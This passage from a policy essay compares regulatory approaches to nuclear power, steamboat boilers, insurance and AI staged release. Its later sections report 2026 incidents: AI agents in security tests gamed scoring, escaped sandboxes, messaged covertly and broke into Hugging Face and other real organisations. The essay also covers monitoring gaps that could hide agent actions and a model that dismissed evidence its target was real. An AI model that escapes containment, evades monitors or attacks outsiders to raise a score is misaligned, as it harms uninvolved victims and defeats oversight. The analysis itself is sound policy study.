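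Critics of nuclear regulation think something like this happened in the United States. Environmental groups worry that the vagueness of "reasonably achievable" could instead make protection too weak. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Will Politics Put More People’s Health at Risk from Radiation Exposure?*, complains that the phrase has no legal definition, so the regulated institutions often interpret it themselves. A published price per person-rem would address both complaints if regulators and operators had to use it.

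### Why American reactors became so expensive

American nuclear reactors became more expensive as more were built, while most products get cheaper. The United States built 107 reactors from 1967 through 1978, and costs more than doubled each time total capacity doubled, according to a review by Van Doren, in *Nuclear Power*.

The cost of nuclear power rose well past the price of coal power, and utilities canceled about half of the reactors they had ordered. The affordability argument can't explain the whole increase. If regulators had added requirements only until plants could afford no more, costs would have stopped rising at about the price of coal power.

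Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) used five decades of data to break down the costs in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. "Soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, made up over half of the rise from 1976 to 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Workers on recent projects installed materials far more slowly than the industry had expected, and repeating an existing design cost more than building it the first time. MIT News reported that safety rules were only one of numerous factors.

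The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favors faster construction, interprets the same study differently. It notes that indirect costs, including those of engineers and managers, made up 72% of the rise over roughly the same period, and says that most observers blame growing regulation for higher labor costs. Both interpretations fit the accounts, which show who the builder paid but not why the work was needed. An engineer might redraw pipes because a new rule arrived during construction, or because the contractor started before finishing the drawings.

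South Korea's standard reactor descends from an American design, yet the cost of building reactors there fell over several decades while the country kept building them. This suggests that safe reactors don't have to become more expensive. The comparison is imperfect, however, because South Korea discovered in 2012 that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of parts.

On this evidence, safety rules caused a substantial part of the rise in American reactor costs, though nobody has measured the share well. Poor management and inexperienced builders would have made reactors expensive under looser rules too.

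### Deaths from the fuels used instead

If strict rules stop a nuclear plant from being built, people get their electricity from other sources, which may be more dangerous. Our World in Data, a research site based at Oxford, estimates that coal causes about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and natural gas about 2.8. Its estimate for nuclear power is 0.03, including deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

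A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If a rule delays it by a year, about 200 more people die if coal makes up the difference, and about 22 if gas does. At 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, the reactor itself would cause about 10 deaths in 40 years of operation, so even a rule that prevented all 10 couldn't justify the delay in either case. If wind or solar power made up the difference, the delay would cause almost no deaths.

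The nuclear figure may be too low because it counts only about 430 deaths from Chernobyl. Some estimates of the eventual toll reach 60,000, which would raise the figure to about 0.64 and the reactor's expected deaths to about 200. A year of coal power causes as many deaths, so a rule that greatly reduced the risk of a meltdown could then be worth a delay of several months. Nuclear power's good safety record also comes from plants that mostly operated under strict rules, so we can't infer from it that plants under looser rules would be as safe.

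### The order to reform the NRC

*Executive Order 14300*, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, noted that the United States authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, while two authorized since then had entered commercial operation. The order told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on applications to keep existing ones running within a year. It also asked for a faster route for small reactors and for staff cuts. The agency had until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules.

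The order also directed the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, which it said lacked a "sound scientific basis". In 2021 the agency had rejected petitions to drop the model. The Department of Energy, which oversees a separate program of test reactors, moved faster. In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had rewritten its own safety orders, dropped the ALARA requirement, and shown the new versions to companies but not to the public.

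Supporters of nuclear power disagree about the order. Devanney, in *Trump's NRC Executive Order*, finds most of it too vague to mean anything. He wanted a firm instruction to replace the radiation model. He thinks the model exaggerates the harm from a release by many orders of magnitude because it ignores the body's ability to repair DNA. Judi Greenwald of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, is more cautious and wants any change to rest on the best available science and a process that keeps the public's trust (Greenwald, 2026).

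Opponents of the order expect people to receive higher doses of radiation under it. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, compares it to policies of 1986 and 1990 that would have exempted low levels of radiation from regulation. Congress overturned those policies. The Union of Concerned Scientists defends the current model as the best method available.

The scientific dispute is hard to settle because the effects of low doses are too small to detect easily among ordinary cancers. But the NRC can stop wasteful spending without settling it, because the $200 million filter fails a cost-benefit test even if the linear model is exactly right.

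### What makes a rule expensive

Some costs of strict rules have little to do with how much safety the rules demand. A reactor builder who has borrowed $5 billion at 8% pays $400 million in interest for each year that an application waits in a queue, and the wait doesn't make the reactor safer. Other delays allow time to gather evidence. A trial can't show within 60 days that a drug is safe throughout pregnancy, because pregnancy lasts nine months.

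Uncertainty about what will satisfy the regulator can cost even more than a strict rule. If a rule requires a thicker wall before construction starts, the builder pays for extra concrete. If an inspector asks for the same wall after the concrete has set, the builder also has to pay for demolition, new drawings and idle workers. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is extremely demanding, but American manufacturers have been able to plan for it since 1982.

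The burden of strict rules also builds up when there is no way to relax them. A single threshold for all drugs stays too strict for pancreatic cancer, however many patients die waiting, unless somebody has the authority and a reason to change it. Under ALARA, a cheaper way of reducing radiation doses can justify a new requirement, but evidence that an old requirement achieves nothing doesn't automatically remove it.

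The NRC's new deadlines address delay without formally lowering the safety standard. Trump's order enforces them by capping the fees the agency can charge. A reactor isn't approved automatically when a review runs late, as a drug could be before 1962. But the order also cuts staff. Reviewers with too little time may reject sound applications or ask fewer questions, and a single question can matter a great deal, as Kelsey's request for better evidence showed.

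## Liability, insurance and industry peer review instead of advance rules

A government can avoid the queues and paperwork of an approval regime by letting companies sell what they like and making them pay for any harm. A company that expects to pay has a reason to take care and can decide for itself which precautions are worth the money. Premise 6 is that liability wouldn't be enough, even with help from insurers and the industry's own inspectors.

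### When liability works

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four questions that decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better.

| Question | Liability does better if | Regulation does better if |
|---|---|---|
| Who understands the risk? | The company knows more than officials, as a roofer does about her own ladders | Officials know more, as when an agency has studied a solvent that small workshops use |
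| Can the company pay? | It has enough money to cover the worst harm | The harm could exceed everything it owns |
| Will victims sue? | They know who hurt them and can prove it | The harm appears decades later or has many possible causes |
| What does it cost to run? | Accidents are rare, so courts have little to do | Checking every product costs less than fighting over the accidents |

The economist Shavell concluded that countries mostly follow this pattern in practice, leaving everyday accidents largely to the courts and regulating serious dangers to health and the environment.

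### A company that can't pay

Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1-in-10,000 risk each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. A precaution that costs $500,000 a year would nearly remove the risk. It is worth about $1 million a year to society, so the company should take it. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100,000 a year. If it cares only about money, it will skip the precaution and accept the small chance of bankruptcy.

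The Hand formula recommends a precaution if B < P × L. A company that thinks only of its own losses uses a different test:

B < P × q × min(L, W)

W is what the company is worth, and q is the chance that victims sue and win. If q is 60%, the precaution saves this company $60,000 a year. Even if victims were certain to win, the company would have to be worth more than $5 billion before the precaution paid for itself. Larger jury awards don't strengthen the incentive, because the company already stands to lose everything.

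Compulsory insurance could solve the problem. An insurer that had to pay the full $10 billion would charge at least $1 million a year, but could charge far less if the company took the precaution, so the company would save money by taking it. This works only if the insurer can check that the company has taken the precaution and can itself pay $10 billion. The insurance must be compulsory because no company would choose to pay $1 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $100,000.

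Regulators make mistakes too, since they often know less about the risk than the company does. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) therefore found that combining the two is generally better than relying on either alone. A rule can require the precautions that nearly every company should take, while the threat of lawsuits encourages companies to address dangers the rule missed.

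### Steamboats under two laws

The United States tried both methods on steamboats in the 19th century. Most boats on the Mississippi and its tributaries used high-pressure steam, which James Watt had opposed as too dangerous. Engineers fitted boilers with safety valves and with lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated. Leveson recounts in a paper reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021) that explosions kept increasing because nobody fully understood what happened inside a boiler.

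After an explosion killed about 60 people at Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society of mechanics and scientists in Philadelphia, to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and showed that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one. They recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, Congress wasn't interested at first. The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, but the House refused to act until the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati that April, killing at least 150 people.

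That July, the U.S. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which relied heavily on punishment after the fact. Crew members whose negligence killed somebody faced up to ten years of hard labor. In a lawsuit, an explosion counted as proof of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. The law also required a boiler inspection every six months, but it set no standard for the inspection, and the owner paid the inspector's $5 fee.

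Few victims of boiler explosions sued. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, attribute this partly to attitudes toward lawsuits and partly to many owners being too poor to pay damages.

In 1852 the U.S. Congress switched to advance rules. Inspectors had to test each passenger steamboat's boilers every year by filling them with water at one and a half times their working pressure. A weak boiler usually leaks or splits in such a test without exploding, because water stores little energy under pressure. Engineers and pilots needed licenses, and nine supervising inspectors received government salaries. At the owners' request, Congress also weakened liability by dropping the provision that treated an explosion as proof of negligence.

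Multiplying Langlois and colleagues' death rates by their estimates of travel gives the number of people that explosions killed on the western rivers.

| Period | Average deaths a year | Deaths per billion miles traveled |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838, mostly before the first law | 67 | 265 |
| 1839–1852, under the first law | 111 | 92 |
| 1853–1860, under the second law | 72 | 28 |

Annual deaths rose after 1838 because people traveled much more, while the risk per mile fell by about two-thirds. Langlois and colleagues found that the first law had no measurable effect on this risk. The risk had been falling since the 1820s as mechanics improved the boats.

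They did find a clear effect from the second law. Deaths fell from 238 in 1852 to 10 in 1853, though 1853 was an unusually good year. If the earlier trend had continued, there would have been about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, but there were only 47. At about 12 deaths per explosion, the difference comes to roughly 1,000 lives.

Some of this improvement probably had other causes. Just before 1852, many boats got a separate pump that kept water flowing to the boiler while the boat was docked, which is when most explosions happened. The gap between predicted and actual explosions also shrank. In 1853 there were 5 explosions, compared with 22 predicted from the trend, but in 1860 there were 6, compared with 10 predicted. The law may partly have hastened improvements that owners would have made anyway.

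Liability still does worse in the comparison, although the first law is a poor test of how well liability works when owners have the money to pay damages. Congress could have required every owner to carry insurance, but it never tried.

### Insurers as inspectors

The 1852 law didn't cover factory boilers. There were hundreds of boilers on land for every one on water, and Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* complained in 1869 that inspection of land boilers amounted to almost nothing.

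Private insurers took over some of the work of inspecting boilers. In April 1865 the steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi, killing well over 1,000 people, despite the federal inspection system. A year later businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, whose inspectors helped set standards for boilers, according to Design World. Hartford had to pay if a boiler it insured exploded, so it had good reason to inspect carefully and to turn away owners who neglected their boilers.

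But factory owners didn't have to buy insurance. Hartford counted 170 explosions across the country in 1880, which killed 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. By 1897 the count had reached 365. Many explosions still happened under voluntary insurance, though these totals don't show that it failed to protect the boilers it covered, since the number of boilers was also growing.

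Inspection also had technical limits. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Investigators blamed a crack inside a riveted seam, where an inspector couldn't see it. A better seam would have removed the danger, but somebody had to require manufacturers to use one. Massachusetts adopted boiler rules after another explosion in 1906, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) produced a national code in 1914 and published it in 1915. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports that some manufacturers opposed the limits on pressure and that several railroad managers wanted different inspection rules. The code was a private document until states wrote it into law, as most eventually did.

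Boilers and other pressure vessels killed 127 people in the United States from 1992 to 2001, about half as many as boilers alone had killed in the single year 1880. The code was only one reason for the decline. Factories had also replaced most of their steam engines with electric motors, and manufacturers had replaced rivets with welds and added automatic controls. Insurers still matter under the code because their employees carry out many of the inspections that states require. The law requires owners to accept inspections, and insurers risk losing money if their inspectors are careless.

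### Shared insurance for nuclear accidents

When American companies first considered building nuclear plants, insurers wouldn't cover the worst accident they could imagine. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry has to pay for one accident and requires companies to arrange the money beforehand.

Today the owner of a large US reactor site must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large US reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor over several years. With about 95 reactors, this brings the total to roughly $16 billion. This money covers harm to the public even if a supplier caused the accident, so victims don't have to work out which company to sue. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if the damage exceeds that total, but it hasn't set aside any money.

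The Price-Anderson Act only partly solves the problem of companies that can't pay for the damage they cause. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, so victims could collect without bankrupting the plant's owner. Claims from a far worse accident would exceed the act's compensation fund. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has passed 10 trillion yen, roughly $70 billion, which is more than four times the American limit.

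The limit also weakens the incentive to take care. In a $16 billion accident, the owner of a single reactor would itself pay about $166 million, or 1%, of other people's losses. It would also lose its reactor, which is a strong incentive, but it would face that loss without any law. The act does give other owners a reason to care about the plant's safety, because a company with 20 reactors could owe $3.3 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

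### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams that include engineers from other companies visit each plant about every two years, watch the operators and grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives have seen how their plants compare with others, and the industry's own property insurer considers the grades.

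American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and they had far fewer unplanned shutdowns. In the Los Angeles Times in 2026, David Victor, a professor on the advisory board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, credited peer review with making plants safer and more profitable. He is not a neutral judge, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident. But reviewers who run reactors can notice bad habits that no rule covers.

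Peer review suited the nuclear industry unusually well. Most utilities had local monopolies in the 1980s, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers to one another. They also knew that another meltdown anywhere could turn the public against every plant.

The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's peer review body, concluded that its influence depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to punish companies that ignored it. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its management was at fault, and the two top executives left the following year.

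Even together, peer review by INPO and regulation by the NRC can miss a serious danger. Both failed to catch the corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

### Who would pay for an AI disaster

A 2026 article in Common Dreams argues that liability can't control the worst risks from AI, because insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that somebody can pay for the harm afterwards. It proposes that Congress require licenses and independent tests for frontier AI, along with insurance and compensation funds. It also proposes making executives personally liable if they approve a model without due care.

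The largest AI developers can pay much more in damages than the company in the earlier example. Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. A company worth that much has a strong financial reason to prevent a $10 billion disaster. But a valuation isn't cash and could collapse after a disaster. Anthropic had also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over a decade, most of it non-cancellable, so in a bankruptcy its suppliers could compete with victims for the remaining assets. A small company that modifies a freely available model may have almost nothing to lose. If a disaster killed most of the population, there would be no courts to enforce liability against any company.

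Defenders of liability reply that it adapts faster than rules. A legislature must describe a danger before regulating it, but a court can decide whether a company took reasonable care with a product nobody had imagined when the law was written. Developers also know more about their models than officials do, which favors liability on Shavell's first question.

The argument for liability instead of advance rules is a good one for ordinary harms, such as when a faulty AI system loses a customer's money. It is weaker when nobody knows what counts as reasonable care, because companies have to guess what a court will decide years later. Ten months after the CrowdStrike outage, a judge had decided only that most of Delta's lawsuit could proceed.

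### Strict liability and its limits

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Victims don't have to prove what a reasonable developer would have done, which helps when the evidence is inside a model that few outsiders understand. The European Union has moved partway toward this with a revised product liability law that covers software, including AI, and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. People who suffer injury or property damage must show that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a law in 2025 that would let people sue AI developers under similar principles.

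Strict liability raises the chance that victims win, but it can't make a company pay more than it has. The company worth $1 billion would still save only about $100,000 a year by taking the $500,000 precaution.

Because a company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts impose extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose one kind of carelessness causes 100 small accidents for every disaster that costs $1 trillion more than the company can pay. If courts added $10 billion in damages for each small accident, the company would have paid that $1 trillion in advance.

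But nobody knows the real ratio of small accidents to disasters, and some disasters might come without any small accidents first. American courts would also have to change their practice. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss, so punitive damages for an accident that did $10 million of harm would usually have to stay below $100 million.

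### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance would need insurers willing to sell it, and in 2025 some were trying to avoid AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. Selling more policies would increase insurers' losses from such a correlated failure.

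In 2025 other insurers, at Lloyd's of London, began backing policies from Armilla, a Canadian company, that pay when an AI system performs badly. Such policies could encourage careful testing, as Hartford's did. But Hartford could learn from more than 100 boiler explosions a year, while insurers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. If the law required full coverage, developers couldn't release models that no insurer would fully cover, so compulsory insurance would amount to an approval regime run by insurers.

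Nuclear law compromises by combining limited liability, required insurance and government backing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes proposals to adapt this combination to AI. Five large developers could match the $16 billion nuclear fund by pledging about $3.2 billion each, which companies of their size could afford. The fund would cover three times the direct losses that large American companies suffered in the CrowdStrike outage. It would cover little of the losses from a trillion-dollar disaster, but it would give each developer a financial reason to worry about the others' carelessness.

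Victor wants AI companies to create their own version of INPO, starting with a small group of large American firms. He thinks Anthropic's proposal to place outside evaluators inside companies serves a similar purpose but lacks the necessary independence. AI developers compete much more fiercely than the utilities did, and they have more to lose by showing rivals how their products work. Victor expects enough independent engineers would do the reviews if the job paid well, which would reduce the need to borrow staff from competitors. He is less hopeful about replacing the NRC's role, because he thinks the American government may have lost the ability to credibly threaten stricter rules.

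## Releasing AI systems early and correcting them

AI companies mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready for customers. They usually release it to a few users first and then to more, correcting it between stages, which they call iterative deployment. This is rapid iteration that limits how many people each failure can reach. If it works well enough, premise 4 is false for AI, because companies can remove the danger by learning from failures that do an acceptable amount of harm.

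### From the sandbox to the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the process into three stages. The company first trains and tests a model in a sandbox, a set of isolated computers meant to keep the model from affecting anything outside. Employees then use the model for practical work, and finally customers get it. The model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Early on, when nobody is sure how the model behaves, OpenAI relies mostly on the sandbox and on monitoring. Later the model has more access to the world, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's training and the safeguards around it.

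Companies often release AI systems to customers in steps. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations and withheld it from the general public. After a release, a company can watch for harmful behavior and then retrain the model, tighten its safeguards or withdraw it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model with "High" ability in a dangerous field. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

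### The case for releasing early

OpenAI argued in a 2023 statement, *Our approach to AI safety*, that it can learn only so much in a laboratory, because it can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. Suppose a fault shows up in one conversation in a million. A hundred testers who each hold 50 conversations a day will see it about once every 200 days. The fault will show up about every ten days in a limited release with 100,000 conversations a day, and about 100 times a day in a full release with 100 million. With the limited release, developers can find the fault fairly quickly while it harms few people.

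Developers can learn similar lessons from internal use. In July 2026 OpenAI described a new model that could keep working toward a goal for a long time. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

Companies may also have to make mistakes before they learn to manage risk well. *Deployment corrections* (2023) asked developers to prepare for cases where their pre-release checks fall short, but nobody can be sure that an emergency plan works until people have used it. By practicing on weak models, a company can discover that its alarms go to the wrong team before such a mistake becomes disastrous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* applies the same reasoning to government, urging officials to establish safeguards now, learn from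 experience and strengthen the rules later.

Both arguments assume that early mistakes will be small and that few people will be exposed to them. The most serious known failures in 2026 happened during testing and training, when the models weren't supposed to reach anybody.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks on their own with software tools. To measure the models' full ability, the company had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have, and it relied on a sandbox to contain the agents.

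No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to leave messages for one another, and then reached the internet. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed, so the agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

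OpenAI let three researchers from Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

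Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset and misused accounts or programs belonging to users of other services, which numbered four according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

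Hugging Face detected the attack itself. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous agent had broken in and that it had told law enforcement, but it didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 an internal alert led OpenAI staff to the agents. They linked the agents to the breach on July 20, and OpenAI disclosed the link publicly on July 21, eight days after the attack ended.

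OpenAI's agents reportedly also broke into an Australian government website and hijacked a German-language one, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own security tests. It began on July 23, and by the next day it had found six runs in which its models had broken into real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April.

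In each test, Anthropic had told the model to break into a fictional target and that it had no internet access. In fact, the computers were connected, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Three models each attacked a different organization:

- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, in four separate runs. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data.
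- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic told the affected organizations on July 27 and the public on July 30. The two organizations it had reached by then hadn't noticed the breaches. Disclosure came a week after the search began, but about three months or more after the first breach.

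### Pauses and repairs

OpenAI blocked the test on July 20, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the prototype. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training runs on hold. It also began requiring monitoring in more of its research. If the staff on duty receive a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

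These measures didn't prevent another escape. In September an agent reached an outside chatbot during a training run that was supposed to have no internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, for 11 days. Before resuming on October 1, it had its own agents attack the training environment, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection.

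OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the replacement, an "offline world" of saved web pages where models can practice without accessing anyone's website. But saved pages can give misleading results, as SpaceX's ground tests did, if a model treats them differently from live ones.

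In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Staged release worked as intended here, since OpenAI found the fault while it could still withhold the model from the public.

Anthropic stopped all its security tests on July 23. It also temporarily halted some training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. It later delayed early training of new frontier models by six weeks but said it had decided this independently of any incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

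In November OpenAI named four outside groups, including METR, that will assess its safety work from inside the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised such assessors "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who objected that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups over time.

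That month California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### How the record meets the five conditions

Neither company's record meets all five conditions for learning from failure.

| Condition | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|
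| Noticed | By the victim first; OpenAI traced it to its agents a week after it ended | Not for about three months in the earliest case |
| Explained | Mostly | Mostly |
| Survivable | Yes | Yes |
| Corrected in time | No | No |
| Confined to those who agreed | No | No |

The breaches at Anthropic were hard to notice because they were rare, occurring in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding even one of the six. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it found them all within two days.

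Both companies could explain their failures in unusual detail because their models write out much of their reasoning before they act, a record that a failed mechanical part doesn't leave. Even so, OpenAI's account emphasizes agents trying to look up solutions to their tasks, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Many already had answers that would have passed, but they mistakenly expected the scorer to check how they had gotten them. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better wouldn't have removed the main reason for the attack.

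METR's conclusions have limits too. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own investigation.

Nobody is known to have died or been injured. The victims could replace stolen credentials and rebuild servers, but leaked data is harder to recover. The harm was limited partly because the agents were pursuing a test score and had no reason to destroy anything. Agents with the same abilities could have done much more damage if they had attacked a hospital's computers.

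Correction was too slow for agents that work this fast. OpenAI restricted their access after an earlier break-in to one of its own systems, then resumed the tests on July 7. The agents were back on the internet the next day. Over the following days, they posted an average of about 280 messages and files every half hour, so they could still do a lot under the new 30-minute rule.

The last condition failed most clearly, because Hugging Face, the companies that Anthropic's models attacked and the owners of the 15 computers had not agreed to take part in any test. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

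### Did correction work?

Defenders of staged release can point out that the companies found the failures and responded before a catastrophe happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". That warning led to another search, two companies stopped valuable work, and OpenAI rebuilt its training environment. The repairs also helped people elsewhere, because the search for weaknesses found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. In Anthropic's three cases, only the newest model stopped by itself when it recognized that its target was real, but Anthropic rightly warns that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend.

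Critics can reply that the companies had no safe trial stage, because their tests reached outsiders. A staged release is supposed to begin where failure is harmless and expand from there. But in their tests, these companies switched off many safeguards that they kept on for customers. When OpenAI later gave its models the instructions and software that customers' versions use, the models' tendency to attack computers outside the test fell by more than a factor of 100 in some experiments. In this respect, the tests were more dangerous to outsiders than the released product would have been.

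The critics have the stronger case on premise 4. The companies learned a great deal, but partly in ways that harmed people who hadn't agreed to the risk, and the first corrections failed. A training environment without internet access could restore the safe stage if it contains the models. OpenAI says its attacking agents found no route to the internet that was trivial to use without its monitors noticing, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This is encouraging, but a sandbox that contains today's models may not contain more capable ones, so OpenAI has to repeat the test for each generation.

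Outside groups have also found weaknesses. In October, METR and Redwood reported several they had discovered earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its products' safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.

Stronger isolation is also expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that physically separating data centers from the internet would require research teams at data centers around the world. He doubted the extra security would be worth it.

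### Whether the incidents were foreseeable

Researchers had known for years about reward hacking, the mechanism behind the Hugging Face attack. It occurs when a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. OpenAI had published an example a decade earlier, in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Precursors to the attack also occurred inside OpenAI in 2026.

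| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this, but the leaders who handled the July incident didn't learn its significance |
| June 27 | An alert led staff to agents that were using a shared service to communicate | Staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken control of the shared service | Took it offline, added restrictions and resumed tests on July 7 |

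Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. That conclusion is easy to reach in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts were followed by no incident, and in June a reasonable person might have seen the messages as a curiosity. That view was much harder to defend by July 5, because the agents had broken into a system that was supposed to help contain them.

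OpenAI could also have used its existing monitors, which read models' reasoning, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident. Even less reliable monitoring would have been worthwhile for agents instructed to break into computers.

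Anthropic reported no earlier escapes of its own that should have warned it. But a computer with an unintended internet connection is an ordinary fault, and Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking the connections beforehand would have helped. The check is a small burden compared with the harm of breaking into a stranger's database, so the Hand formula would require it even if the fault were quite unlikely.

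### When a model can recognize a test

Anthropic's models mistook real computers for part of a test, an error that matters for all safety testing. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet connection was real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it treated as proof that the setup was staged.

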